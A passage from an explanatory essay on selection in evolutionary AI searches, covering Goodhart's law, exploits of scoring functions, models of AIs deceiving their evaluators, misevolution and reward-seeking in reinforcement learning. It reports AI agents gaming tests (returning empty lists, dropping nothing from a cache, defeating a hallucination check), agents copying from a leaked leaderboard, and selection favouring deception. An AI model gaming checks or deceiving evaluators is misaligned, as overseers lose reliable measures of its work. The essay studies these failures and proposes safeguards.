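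| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| C | fail | fail | fail | pass | 1 |

A dominates B because it passes every test B passes and one more. No agent dominates C, because only C passes test 4. The front is therefore A and C.

Pareto fronts work best with few objectives. If 100 candidates have random scores on two unrelated objectives, about five will be on the front. With five such objectives, about 44 will be. With dozens, nearly every candidate is on the front, so the front gives the search little direction.

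Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, copes better with many tests. To choose one parent, the program does the following:

1. It puts the tests in a random order.
2. It keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first test.
3. From those, it keeps only the ones with the best result on the next test, and so on.
4. It stops when one candidate is left. If the tests run out first, it picks one of the remaining candidates at random.

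In the example, C becomes the parent when test 4 comes first, which happens a quarter of the time, and A becomes the parent otherwise. B never does, although a roulette wheel based on the totals would choose it a third of the time. Lexicase selection therefore favors some low scorers over others. C has a good chance because it can do something the others can't, while B has no such ability.

In a related approach, the GEPA system treats each validation case as a separate objective and chooses parents from the resulting Pareto front. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, compared it with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on ten problems, using two language models. GEPA got the best result least often, but the systems also differ in how they write prompts and test programs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the selection rule.

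These methods can preserve agents that exploit a faulty test. Suppose C passes test 4 by cheating. A search that selects by total score would probably drop C, but lexicase selection would choose it as a parent a quarter of the time, and C would stay on the Pareto front until another agent passed test 4.

### Testing in stages

Staged evaluation saves money by giving every candidate a short test and reserving longer tests for the promising ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, Zhang and colleagues first tested each agent on ten tasks, then gave 50 more to every agent that could still edit code. An agent went on to a 200-task test only if it solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and was among the top two in the archive.

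A short first stage misjudges many candidates. In the Polyglot run, an agent had to solve more than 40% of the first ten tasks, or at least five, to reach the longer test. The best agent in that run scored 38%, and an agent with that success rate would pass the first stage only about a third of the time. An agent that fails this stage can stay in the archive, but with a very rough score.

GEPA has a stricter first stage, in which a new candidate must do better than its parent on a small batch of cases before it gets the full test. This rule immediately discards most of the harmful variants, along with neutral ones, however lenient the later stages are. If such variants matter as stepping stones, designers should use the first stage to catch broken programs and a longer test to judge smaller differences.

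### Held-out tests

A search can also fit its tests too closely. Cheng and colleagues evolved rules for using cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at any time. Rules scored on a single pattern of availability did worse on other patterns. A held-out test can detect this because it uses cases that play no part in selection.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a milder case. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved probes improved on the starting design, but the improvement was smaller on test data than in the scores from the search.

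A held-out test stays reliable only if nobody uses it to choose between many candidates. If someone does, the winner's score on it will be too high, because the test has become part of the selection process.

### Tests that evolve with the candidates

Another approach is to make the tests harder as the candidates improve, as POET does with obstacle courses. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that write mathematical proofs. The first agent solved almost no competition problems, so a hard set of problems would have given nearly every early variant a score of zero. An easy set would soon have stopped distinguishing between the better variants.

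The search used 76 problems at a time, from three levels of difficulty. After each generation, if the best agent had solved more than 30% of them, the search replaced some of the problems that every agent in that generation had solved. The new problems came from the same level, or from the next one if the best agent had solved at least 70% of its current level.

Scores on different sets of problems aren't comparable, so the program also tested the best agent on each new set. If that agent's score dropped from 0.40 to 0.32, for example, the program would multiply all scores on the new set by 1.25. By the end of the run, the product of these adjustments had reached 3.17.

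| Agent | Share of 244 held-out problems solved |
|---|---|
| First agent | 12.7% |
| Best agent, fixed problems | 32.0% |
| Best agent, changing problems | 45.1% |

The comparison slightly favours the run with changing problems, because Li and colleagues tried eight of its evolved agents on the held-out test and only two from the other run. The gap of about 32 problems is too large to be luck on the test alone, but with only one run of each kind, we can't tell how much the results vary between runs. The held-out score also didn't rise steadily. One agent from the ninth generation had scored well on the problems used at that point but solved only 11.9% of the held-out ones.

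This experiment used a fixed definition of success, with Lean, a program that checks proofs, determining whether an agent had solved a problem. Other systems change the judge as well as the candidates, so that it can assess new kinds of candidate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the judge and the candidates may then settle on shared mistakes, unless something outside the loop, such as human preferences, constrains them.

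### Proxy fitness and Goodhart's law

A proxy fitness is a measured score that stands in for what the designers want. Lehman gives the example of a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. Designers can easily measure its accuracy, but the lender also needs decisions that are lawful and fair.

A proxy often works well until somebody optimizes for it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

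Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Suppose that

score = true quality + error

and that quality and error are independent. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.

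Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. The winner's true quality is therefore only about 1.8 above average, compared with 2.5 for the candidate a perfect test would have selected.

| Candidates | Best score | Winner's true quality | True quality with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
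| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

More generally, if σ_Q is the standard deviation of quality and σ_E that of error, the true share of the winner's score is

σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

If the error were twice as large, the top scorer among 100 candidates would have a true quality only 1.1 above average. The larger error would lower the top scorer's true quality as much as cutting the number of candidates from 100 to ten.

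This kind of error makes selection less efficient but doesn't reverse it. The winner is worse than its score suggests, yet choosing from more candidates still produces a better winner. In the same model, when two random candidates have different scores, the lower scorer is truly better a quarter of the time.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The arithmetic changes when very large errors are more common than in a bell curve. Exploits produce such errors. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 uses an exploit that adds 10 points to its score without affecting its quality, and everything else is as before.

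| Candidates | Winner's true quality, no exploits | Winner's true quality, with exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

With 100 candidates, the chance that any of them has the exploit is about 10%. With 1,000, the chance is 63%, and a candidate that has it almost always wins, so the search would do better to stop at 100. With 10,000, about ten candidates have the exploit, and the winner is the best of those ten. If the errors have an even heavier tail, such as a power law, the winner's expected quality eventually falls back to the average.

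Smith found both patterns in real programs. A language model wrote each program in a single attempt, so the programs were selected from a pool rather than evolved. In the first pool, of 114 programs, a higher score on the quick test usually meant a better program, but the top scorer was a very bad one. Larger samples were more likely to include this one program, and it was always chosen when they did, so they gave worse results on average. The second pool contained no such program, and larger samples kept improving the results until the benefit levelled off.

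Evolution adds a further problem, because agents pass exploits on to their children. An agent with an exploit gets the same inflated score every time it is tested, and so do most of its children. If an agent scored well only by luck, a second test will show that, and its children's scores will roughly match their real ability.

### Exploits in practice

People who run evolutionary searches have shared stories about exploits for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) was the first published collection of them. In a well-known case, GenProg, a program that evolves bug fixes, had to repair a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg passed them with a version that always returned an empty list.

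Language models can invent more elaborate exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who work with AlphaEvolve, reports that exploits are a frequent cause of failure. In one search, AlphaEvolve wrote a new type of list that redefined "length". Having a second AI agent check each experiment for common loopholes before it started helped, but new exploits still often appeared during the search.

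Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in systems research when they evolved code to detect failures in teams of AI agents. Some versions got high scores by skipping a stage of the evaluation. They recommend scoring correctness, efficiency and robustness together, and adding tests to catch cheating.

Many exploits come from something the designers forgot to check. A language model stores information about earlier text in a cache, and *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide what to drop when the cache must shrink. Two of the first four runs scored 95.6, the same as a full cache, because their programs dropped nothing. The evaluator didn't check whether each program's list of what to keep was short enough.

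A line of code fixes a loophole like that, but *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) observes that after each fix, systems tend to game something else that nobody was measuring. Designers can at least stop agents from changing the scoring system. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a component the agents couldn't change rechecked every proof and rejected commands that mark a proof as unfinished. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models improve the code around other agents, lets the models read the test results but not write to the evaluation system. Some tasks require web searches, so a second AI system reads the full records to check whether the answers were looked up.

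### A proxy that kept rising

Smith's DNA experiments are the clearest measured case of Goodhart's law in this kind of search. The quick test used 15 proteins. Smith later scored saved versions of the programs on a fuller benchmark of 53, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

In one run, an agent kept revising the same program to improve its score on the quick test. That score eventually passed 1.0, compared with 0.87 for the best program written in a single attempt. But on the full benchmark, the program improved from 0.816 to 0.844 by the middle of the run, then fell to 0.699 with later revisions.

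This was the steepest fall in the study, but other runs showed the same pattern. Smith also tried three evolutionary program searches, including OpenEvolve. Programs from the last phase of those runs scored about 1.0 on the quick test, but on real data they scored 0.58 to 0.60 or returned nothing. Programs from the middle of the runs did well. The best program in the study scored 0.882 on the full benchmark and came from a run whose quick-test score never passed 0.84.

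A rising score can also hide a lack of progress. Ban and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve a Gomoku program, and the selection score doubled from 150 to 313. They then compared the versions on 1,756 fixed positions. The third version played well in 522 positions where the original program hadn't, and did worse in only 139. Two later versions played worse in some positions and improved in none, and the last version hardly changed how the program played. The final program was still better than the original, but nearly all of the real improvement had come early.

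### What an archive does with a faulty score

A search that keeps only one candidate discards a legitimate program as soon as an exploit outscores it. In a later run of the cache experiment, the best program at iteration 1,073 was legitimate and used a promising method. By iteration 1,264, the search had replaced it with an exploit. The researchers went back to the earlier program and reported it as their result.

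An archive can hold both an agent that cheats on the test and an honest agent that scores lower. When Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't run, one agent got a perfect score of 2.0 by defeating the test instead of solving the problem, while the archive still held an honest agent that scored 1.67. Smith's saved versions are stronger evidence for keeping lower scorers, because some of them did much better on the full benchmark than the programs that replaced them.

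A candidate that scores low because it doesn't exploit flaws in the proxy may already be the best in the archive, but identifying it requires a better test. This differs from a stepping stone, which is useful for the better variants it can lead to.

Archives also keep exploits, sometimes in large numbers. Dharna and colleagues describe two MAP-Elites searches where this happened. One, called ACES, collected programming puzzles in a grid with a cell for each combination of ten skills. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills each puzzle needed. In a run that started with only three puzzles, the first model added comments to simple puzzles describing them as needing advanced skills, and the second model labelled them accordingly. The puzzles filled most of the grid, so they appeared varied when they were not. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments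 from the second model.

The other search, Rainbow Teaming, looked for prompts that expose weaknesses in a language model's safety training. A classifier scored how unsafe the model's replies were, but some of the prompts were so strange that they confused the classifier too. It rated safe replies as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. A judge that compared replies with one another was less prone to this error.

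In MAP-Elites, if a way of exploiting the fitness function works in every cell, candidates that use it can replace candidates that don't in one cell after another, and the replaced candidates are permanently deleted. An archive that never deletes anything would keep them, but the search would also keep breeding from the candidates that use the exploit.

The simplified parent rule from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which weights each agent by its score divided by one more than its number of children, slows the spread of an exploit but doesn't stop it. Suppose an archive holds ten agents that score 40% honestly and one that scores 100% by cheating, and none has children yet. The cheating agent has a 20% chance of becoming the next parent, compared with 100% in a search that always breeds from the top scorer. If it has a child, its own weight halves, but the child inherits the exploit and starts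 with full weight, so the chance that the next parent comes from this family rises to 27%.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a defence against this in Vesper, the program search that does more reasoning about fewer programs. After each program gets its score, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the test. Programs that fail this check can't become parents. The check is itself a proxy, and over many generations selection may favour exploits that the checker doesn't detect.

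Stored exploits can also spread by routes the designers didn't plan. In Smith's study, a data leak let two agents read the leaderboard during runs that were meant to be independent. Both submitted exact copies of the winning program from the run in which true quality had collapsed. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

These cases suggest some rules for using an archive when the score is imperfect. The program should record which version of the evaluator produced each score, so that designers can rescore the archive after fixing a loophole. It should keep known exploits for study but never breed from them. At the end of the run, designers should test candidates stored at different stages on held-out cases instead of taking the top scorer. Smith scored 256 saved versions this way. But choosing the best of 256 on a held-out test also inflates the winner's score, so designers need another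 set of cases to estimate its quality without that bias.

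## What selection favours over many generations

A flawed score does more damage in a long search than in a single round of selection, because each generation builds on what the last one kept, including traits that nobody measured. Biologists have a formula for how the average of any such trait changes between generations, and it also applies to AIs.

### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price worked out the formula around 1970. It splits the change in a trait's average into two parts. The selection part arises because some candidates leave more offspring than others, and the inheritance part arises because offspring can differ from their parents. Write z for a candidate's trait value, f for its fitness, f̄ for the average fitness, and z′ for the average trait value of its offspring. Then

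change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E[z′ − z]

The covariance, Cov, is positive if fitter candidates tend to have more of the trait and negative if they tend to have less. E is an average over the parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

Suppose the trait is the share of dangerous requests that an agent refuses, and the population contains two types of agent. The numbers in this example are invented.

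| Type | Share of population | Fitness | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 3 | 80% |
| B | 50% | 1 | 90% |

Type A leaves three-quarters of the offspring. If offspring were exactly like their parents, the average refusal rate would fall from 85% to 82.5%, and this drop of 2.5 points is the selection part. If each offspring's refusal rate is also two points lower than its parent's, the inheritance part is a further drop of 2 points, and the average falls to 80.5%. This can happen even if the fitness function doesn't penalize refusals, as long as the agents with better scores refuse less often.

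The trait can also be fitness itself. If offspring are identical to their parents, average fitness rises by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. In this example, it rises from 2 to 2.5. This is a version of R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls without mutation. With mutation, the inheritance part can cancel or outweigh the gain.

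### AIs that design their successors

Harris also models AIs that design their own successors. Each AI is a program on an infinite tree, with branches to the successors it might design. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power its successors get. Humans set that amount but can't control which successors the program proposes. A single step can change almost everything about a program, and no lineage returns to an earlier design.

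What matters in the long run is how fast a program's whole lineage grows. Start with one unit of program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the size of its lineage after s generations. The lineage exponent is

gₙ = limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows

This equals the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness in the lineage. Take two programs with invented fitness values:

| Program | Own fitness | Fitness of all its descendants | Lineage size after 1, 2, 3 and 10 generations | Exponent |
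|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 512 | 2 |

A's lineage is larger for two generations, but then B's overtakes it and eventually makes up almost the whole population. This is a mathematical form of the stepping-stone argument. The Huxley-Gödel Machine applies a similar idea when it evaluates parents by their descendants.

A program's exponent can never be lower than that of any of its descendants, since their lineages are part of its own. A branch whose exponent falls below the original program's shrinks towards zero as a share of the population, however well it does at first. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has a fitness of 1 and its two possible successors have 1.5 and 0.5. Each later step changes fitness by half as much as the step before. Descendants of the better successor can get arbitrarily close to 2, while descendants of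 the worse one never reach 1. Because the loss in this example is permanent, the theory leaves open whether any particular loss is a stepping stone to fitter programs.

### When fitness reaches its maximum

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program designs a single successor half as fit as itself, the whole population gets worse, because there are no better successors to select.

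Harris considers two conditions that prevent this. Under the weaker one, every program has at least some fixed probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean of fitness is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness, but average fitness can keep rising and falling. The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only makes further copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value.

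The proof is easy to follow with numbers. Let the highest reachable fitness be 10 and η be 0.1, and look at the locked copies with fitness above 9.5:

1. These copies multiply by more than 9.5 in each generation.
2. Unlocked programs with fitness above 9.5 multiply by at most 10, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies. The unlocked remainder therefore multiplies by at most 9.
3. All other programs have a fitness of 9.5 or less, so they multiply by at most 9.5.

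The fit locked copies therefore outgrow everything else. The same argument works for any threshold between 9 and 10, so the average must approach 10.

Locking keeps a population from losing progress, as elitist selection does for a single candidate. It also leaves nearly the whole population as programs that have stopped changing. The theorem gives no time limit, so we can't tell from it whether a search of 80 iterations would get anywhere near the maximum.

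The result fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can then be so fit that its offspring swamp all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those offspring are useless. This can happen repeatedly, and each time useless programs can make up a large part of the population, while average fitness reaches ever higher peaks.

### Capability and deception

Harris then asks what happens if an AI can gain fitness by deceiving its evaluators. In this version of the model, total fitness is the sum of a contribution from capability and one from deception:

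f = f_C + f_D

Suppose capability can add up to 8 points to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. Under η-locking, average fitness converges to 10, which a program can reach only with the maximum of both. Selection therefore favours deception as well as capability, even though evaluators want only capability.

Deceptive programs spread faster when the bonus for deception is larger. With a two-point bonus, the ratio of the most deceptive programs to equally capable honest ones grows about ninefold in ten generations. With a bonus of only 0.1 points, it would grow by 13%, so a search that stops early might never reveal the problem.

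The result depends on the assumption that capability and deception are inherited independently and simply add up. If deception took effort away from real work, or if evaluators usually caught it and rejected the program, the theorem wouldn't apply. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, alliances, and AIs that adjust their designs to how humans behave. It doesn't allow lineages to merge, although model merging already does this. It also has no genetic drift, because it tracks population shares that can become tiny without reaching zero. In a real search with 20 agents, program B's lineage could easily disappear before its better descendants appeared.

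Reaching maximum fitness isn't necessarily good for people. If a program's expected value to people depends smoothly on its fitness, the population's average value settles at that of the fittest programs, which may be low if the fitness function is poor. Even a population with a high average value can contain catastrophic programs. If one program in a million is catastrophic, a population of ten million contains about ten.

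### Does natural selection favour selfish AIs?

Harris assumes that humans keep control of computing power. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a broader argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) about what happens as that control weakens:

1. Natural selection doesn't require biology. It happens wherever there is variation, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others.
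2. AIs meet these conditions. Developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy the successful ones more.
3. Competition between companies and between countries pushes people to hand over more decisions to AIs and to neglect safety, which leaves selection with more influence over which AIs spread.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
5. AIs will therefore tend to become selfish, and humans may lose control of them.

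*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can have such traits without wanting anything. For example, AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs count as selfish, because people then have less control over how the new AIs work.

The first two premises are fairly safe, and every search in the earlier sections satisfies them. The fourth is much more open to dispute. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that selection can resemble natural selection to varying degrees. When people choose which AIs to copy with a purpose in mind, the process is closer to domestication. Farmers and dog breeders have often selected for docility, and AI developers can do the same, even in a fiercely competitive market. Boudry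 and Friederich do accept that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the same reasoning to conclude that AI is selected for usefulness, which makes it submissive rather than domineering. It identifies sycophancy as the danger, because an AI that flatters its users can confirm their unrealistic or extreme beliefs.

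Sycophancy is also a problem for the domestication argument. Users liked agreeable answers and training rewarded what users liked, so developers bred flatterers without intending to. Dog breeders likewise wanted bulldogs with flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Domestication produces the traits that breeders reward and whatever comes with them, and Harris's deception result shows how this can go wrong while humans are still making every choice. I think Boudry and Friederich are right that selection alone doesn't make AIs selfish, but their reply is reassuring only as long as people control the copying and can see what they are selecting for.

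### Traits that nobody measures

A trait that doesn't affect the score is neutral in the search, even if it matters a lot to people. An example is an agent's habit of asking for confirmation before it deletes files, if the benchmark never tests for it. The Price equation shows how such a trait can still change.

Genetic drift can change it, and is as likely to spread the confirmation step as to remove it.

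The trait can also change through hitchhiking. If one edit both improves the agent's search tool and removes the confirmation step, the agent's score rises and its descendants inherit both changes. The covariance between fitness and caution is then negative, even though the evaluator doesn't measure caution.

Finally, changes may remove the trait more often than they restore it. Suppose 5% of new agents whose parent had a confirmation step lose it, and 1% of those whose parent lacked it regain it. If all agents start with the step, an average of 62% will still have it after ten generations and 20% after fifty. A larger population doesn't prevent this loss, because the bias is in the changes.

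Keeping neutral and harmful variants adds to the risk, because it lets more changes build up between one improvement and the next. If each accepted change has a 2% chance of removing a safeguard, a lineage with five accepted changes has about a 10% chance of losing it, and one with 25 has about a 40% chance. This comparison overstates the added risk if a search that keeps only improvements makes larger edits, since one large edit can remove several safeguards.

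### Safety loss in self-evolving agents

There is evidence that agents lose safety in this way. Shao and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" for it in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes misevolution through memory, where an agent stores its successful cases and copies them later, from misevolution through tools, where it keeps reusing tools it wrote or found online. For example, a customer-service agent that stores its highest-rated conversations might learn to give refunds the company doesn't allow, because customers rate those conversations highly.

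*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents as they learned from experience in a household environment and on the web. In the household environment, the researchers checked every 20 steps how often attacks got the agent to behave unsafely. The rate rose sharply at the start and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Everything in the agents' memories came from harmless tasks, so they weren't copying bad examples.

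These agents changed by adding to their memories and didn't compete with one another for offspring. The results therefore describe how safety changes along a single lineage, which is closer to the inheritance part of the Price equation than to the selection part. Unsafe behaviour can arise without anyone selecting for it, and the results don't measure how much selection between lineages would add.

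Shao and colleagues hypothesise three causes. Developers usually add safety training late, so it may be shallow and easy to wear away. Agents also trust outside information and their own past experience too much. And repeated practice at reaching goals may strengthen an agent's focus on the goal until it neglects safety rules.

### Selection inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no population of separate agents, but it does select among the things a single model might do. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this that closely resembles the replicator equation, the standard formula for how competing types spread. Write π for the probability that the model produces a certain answer, α for the learning rate and F for the net push that training gives the answer. Each update then changes the probability by

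α · π · F + noise

With α = 0.1 and F = 0.5, an answer with a 10% probability gains 0.5 percentage points, while one with a 0.1% probability gains 0.005. Rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first, even when it is as successful as common behaviour. F also includes the effects of training on other answers, because all answers depend on the same weights. A behaviour can therefore spread because it resembles something that earns reward, which is a kind of hitchhiking.

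Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its grader rewards and does that, whatever the task.

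An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets practised in 1,000 attempts if there are ten environments, but in only ten attempts if there are 1,000. Reward-seeking, a habit of thinking about the grader, can be practised in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to take over.

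This works only if thinking about the grader gives the model an advantage on average, and if the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't make reward-seeking more effective, an assumption its author calls unrealistic. Varied training also favours useful general skills, such as arithmetic, for the same reason.

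The evidence on real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In December, vigji tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo 3 was trained differently, so this doesn't refute the first result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

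### Safeguards

Harris recommends an objective fitness function that involves no human judgment, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would remove direct selection for deceiving human evaluators, but Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit the test. Many things people want from an AI also have no objective test. Using a language model as the judge is only a partial solution, because selection would then favour programs that fool the model, and some of their tricks might also work on people.

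Harris also recommends capping fitness. A benchmark scored from 0 to 100% already has an upper limit, and designers can cap the number of copies any program gets. Such limits help stop one freak success from filling the population with its failed offspring, but they don't limit how much harm a single program can do.

A more direct safeguard is to admit agents to the archive only if they pass safety tests. An agent that fails can't become a parent, whatever its score, so the trait is no longer neutral. But the tests will miss some unsafe agents, and selecting for agents that pass can favour those that pass without being safe (Goodhart's law). If 3% of new agents are unsafe and the tests catch 95% of those, a search that produces 200 agents still has about a 26% chance of admitting at least one unsafe agent. That agent's children will probably pass too, because they inherit whatever the tests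 missed.

The safety test should compare each agent with a fixed standard, such as the original agent, as well as with its parent. If the test only compares each child with its parent and allows it to be one point less safe, a lineage can lose 20 points in 20 generations without ever failing.

If the program records every agent's parent and every change to its code, designers who discover a dangerous trait can trace it to where it first appeared, remove all the descendants that inherited it, and continue from an earlier archived version. Tracing is harder when a trait results from several changes that were harmless on their own, or when agents copy from outside their lineage, as two of Smith's agents did when they found the leaderboard.

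Sandboxing means running agents in an isolated environment, where they can't reach other systems and have limited time and computing power. Zhang and colleagues used both sandboxing and traceable lineages for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A sandbox limits the harm an agent can do during the search, but it doesn't affect which traits spread, and some tasks can't be tested without web access. Its protection ends when designers deploy the winning agent, so they need to test that agent first for traits the search didn't measure.
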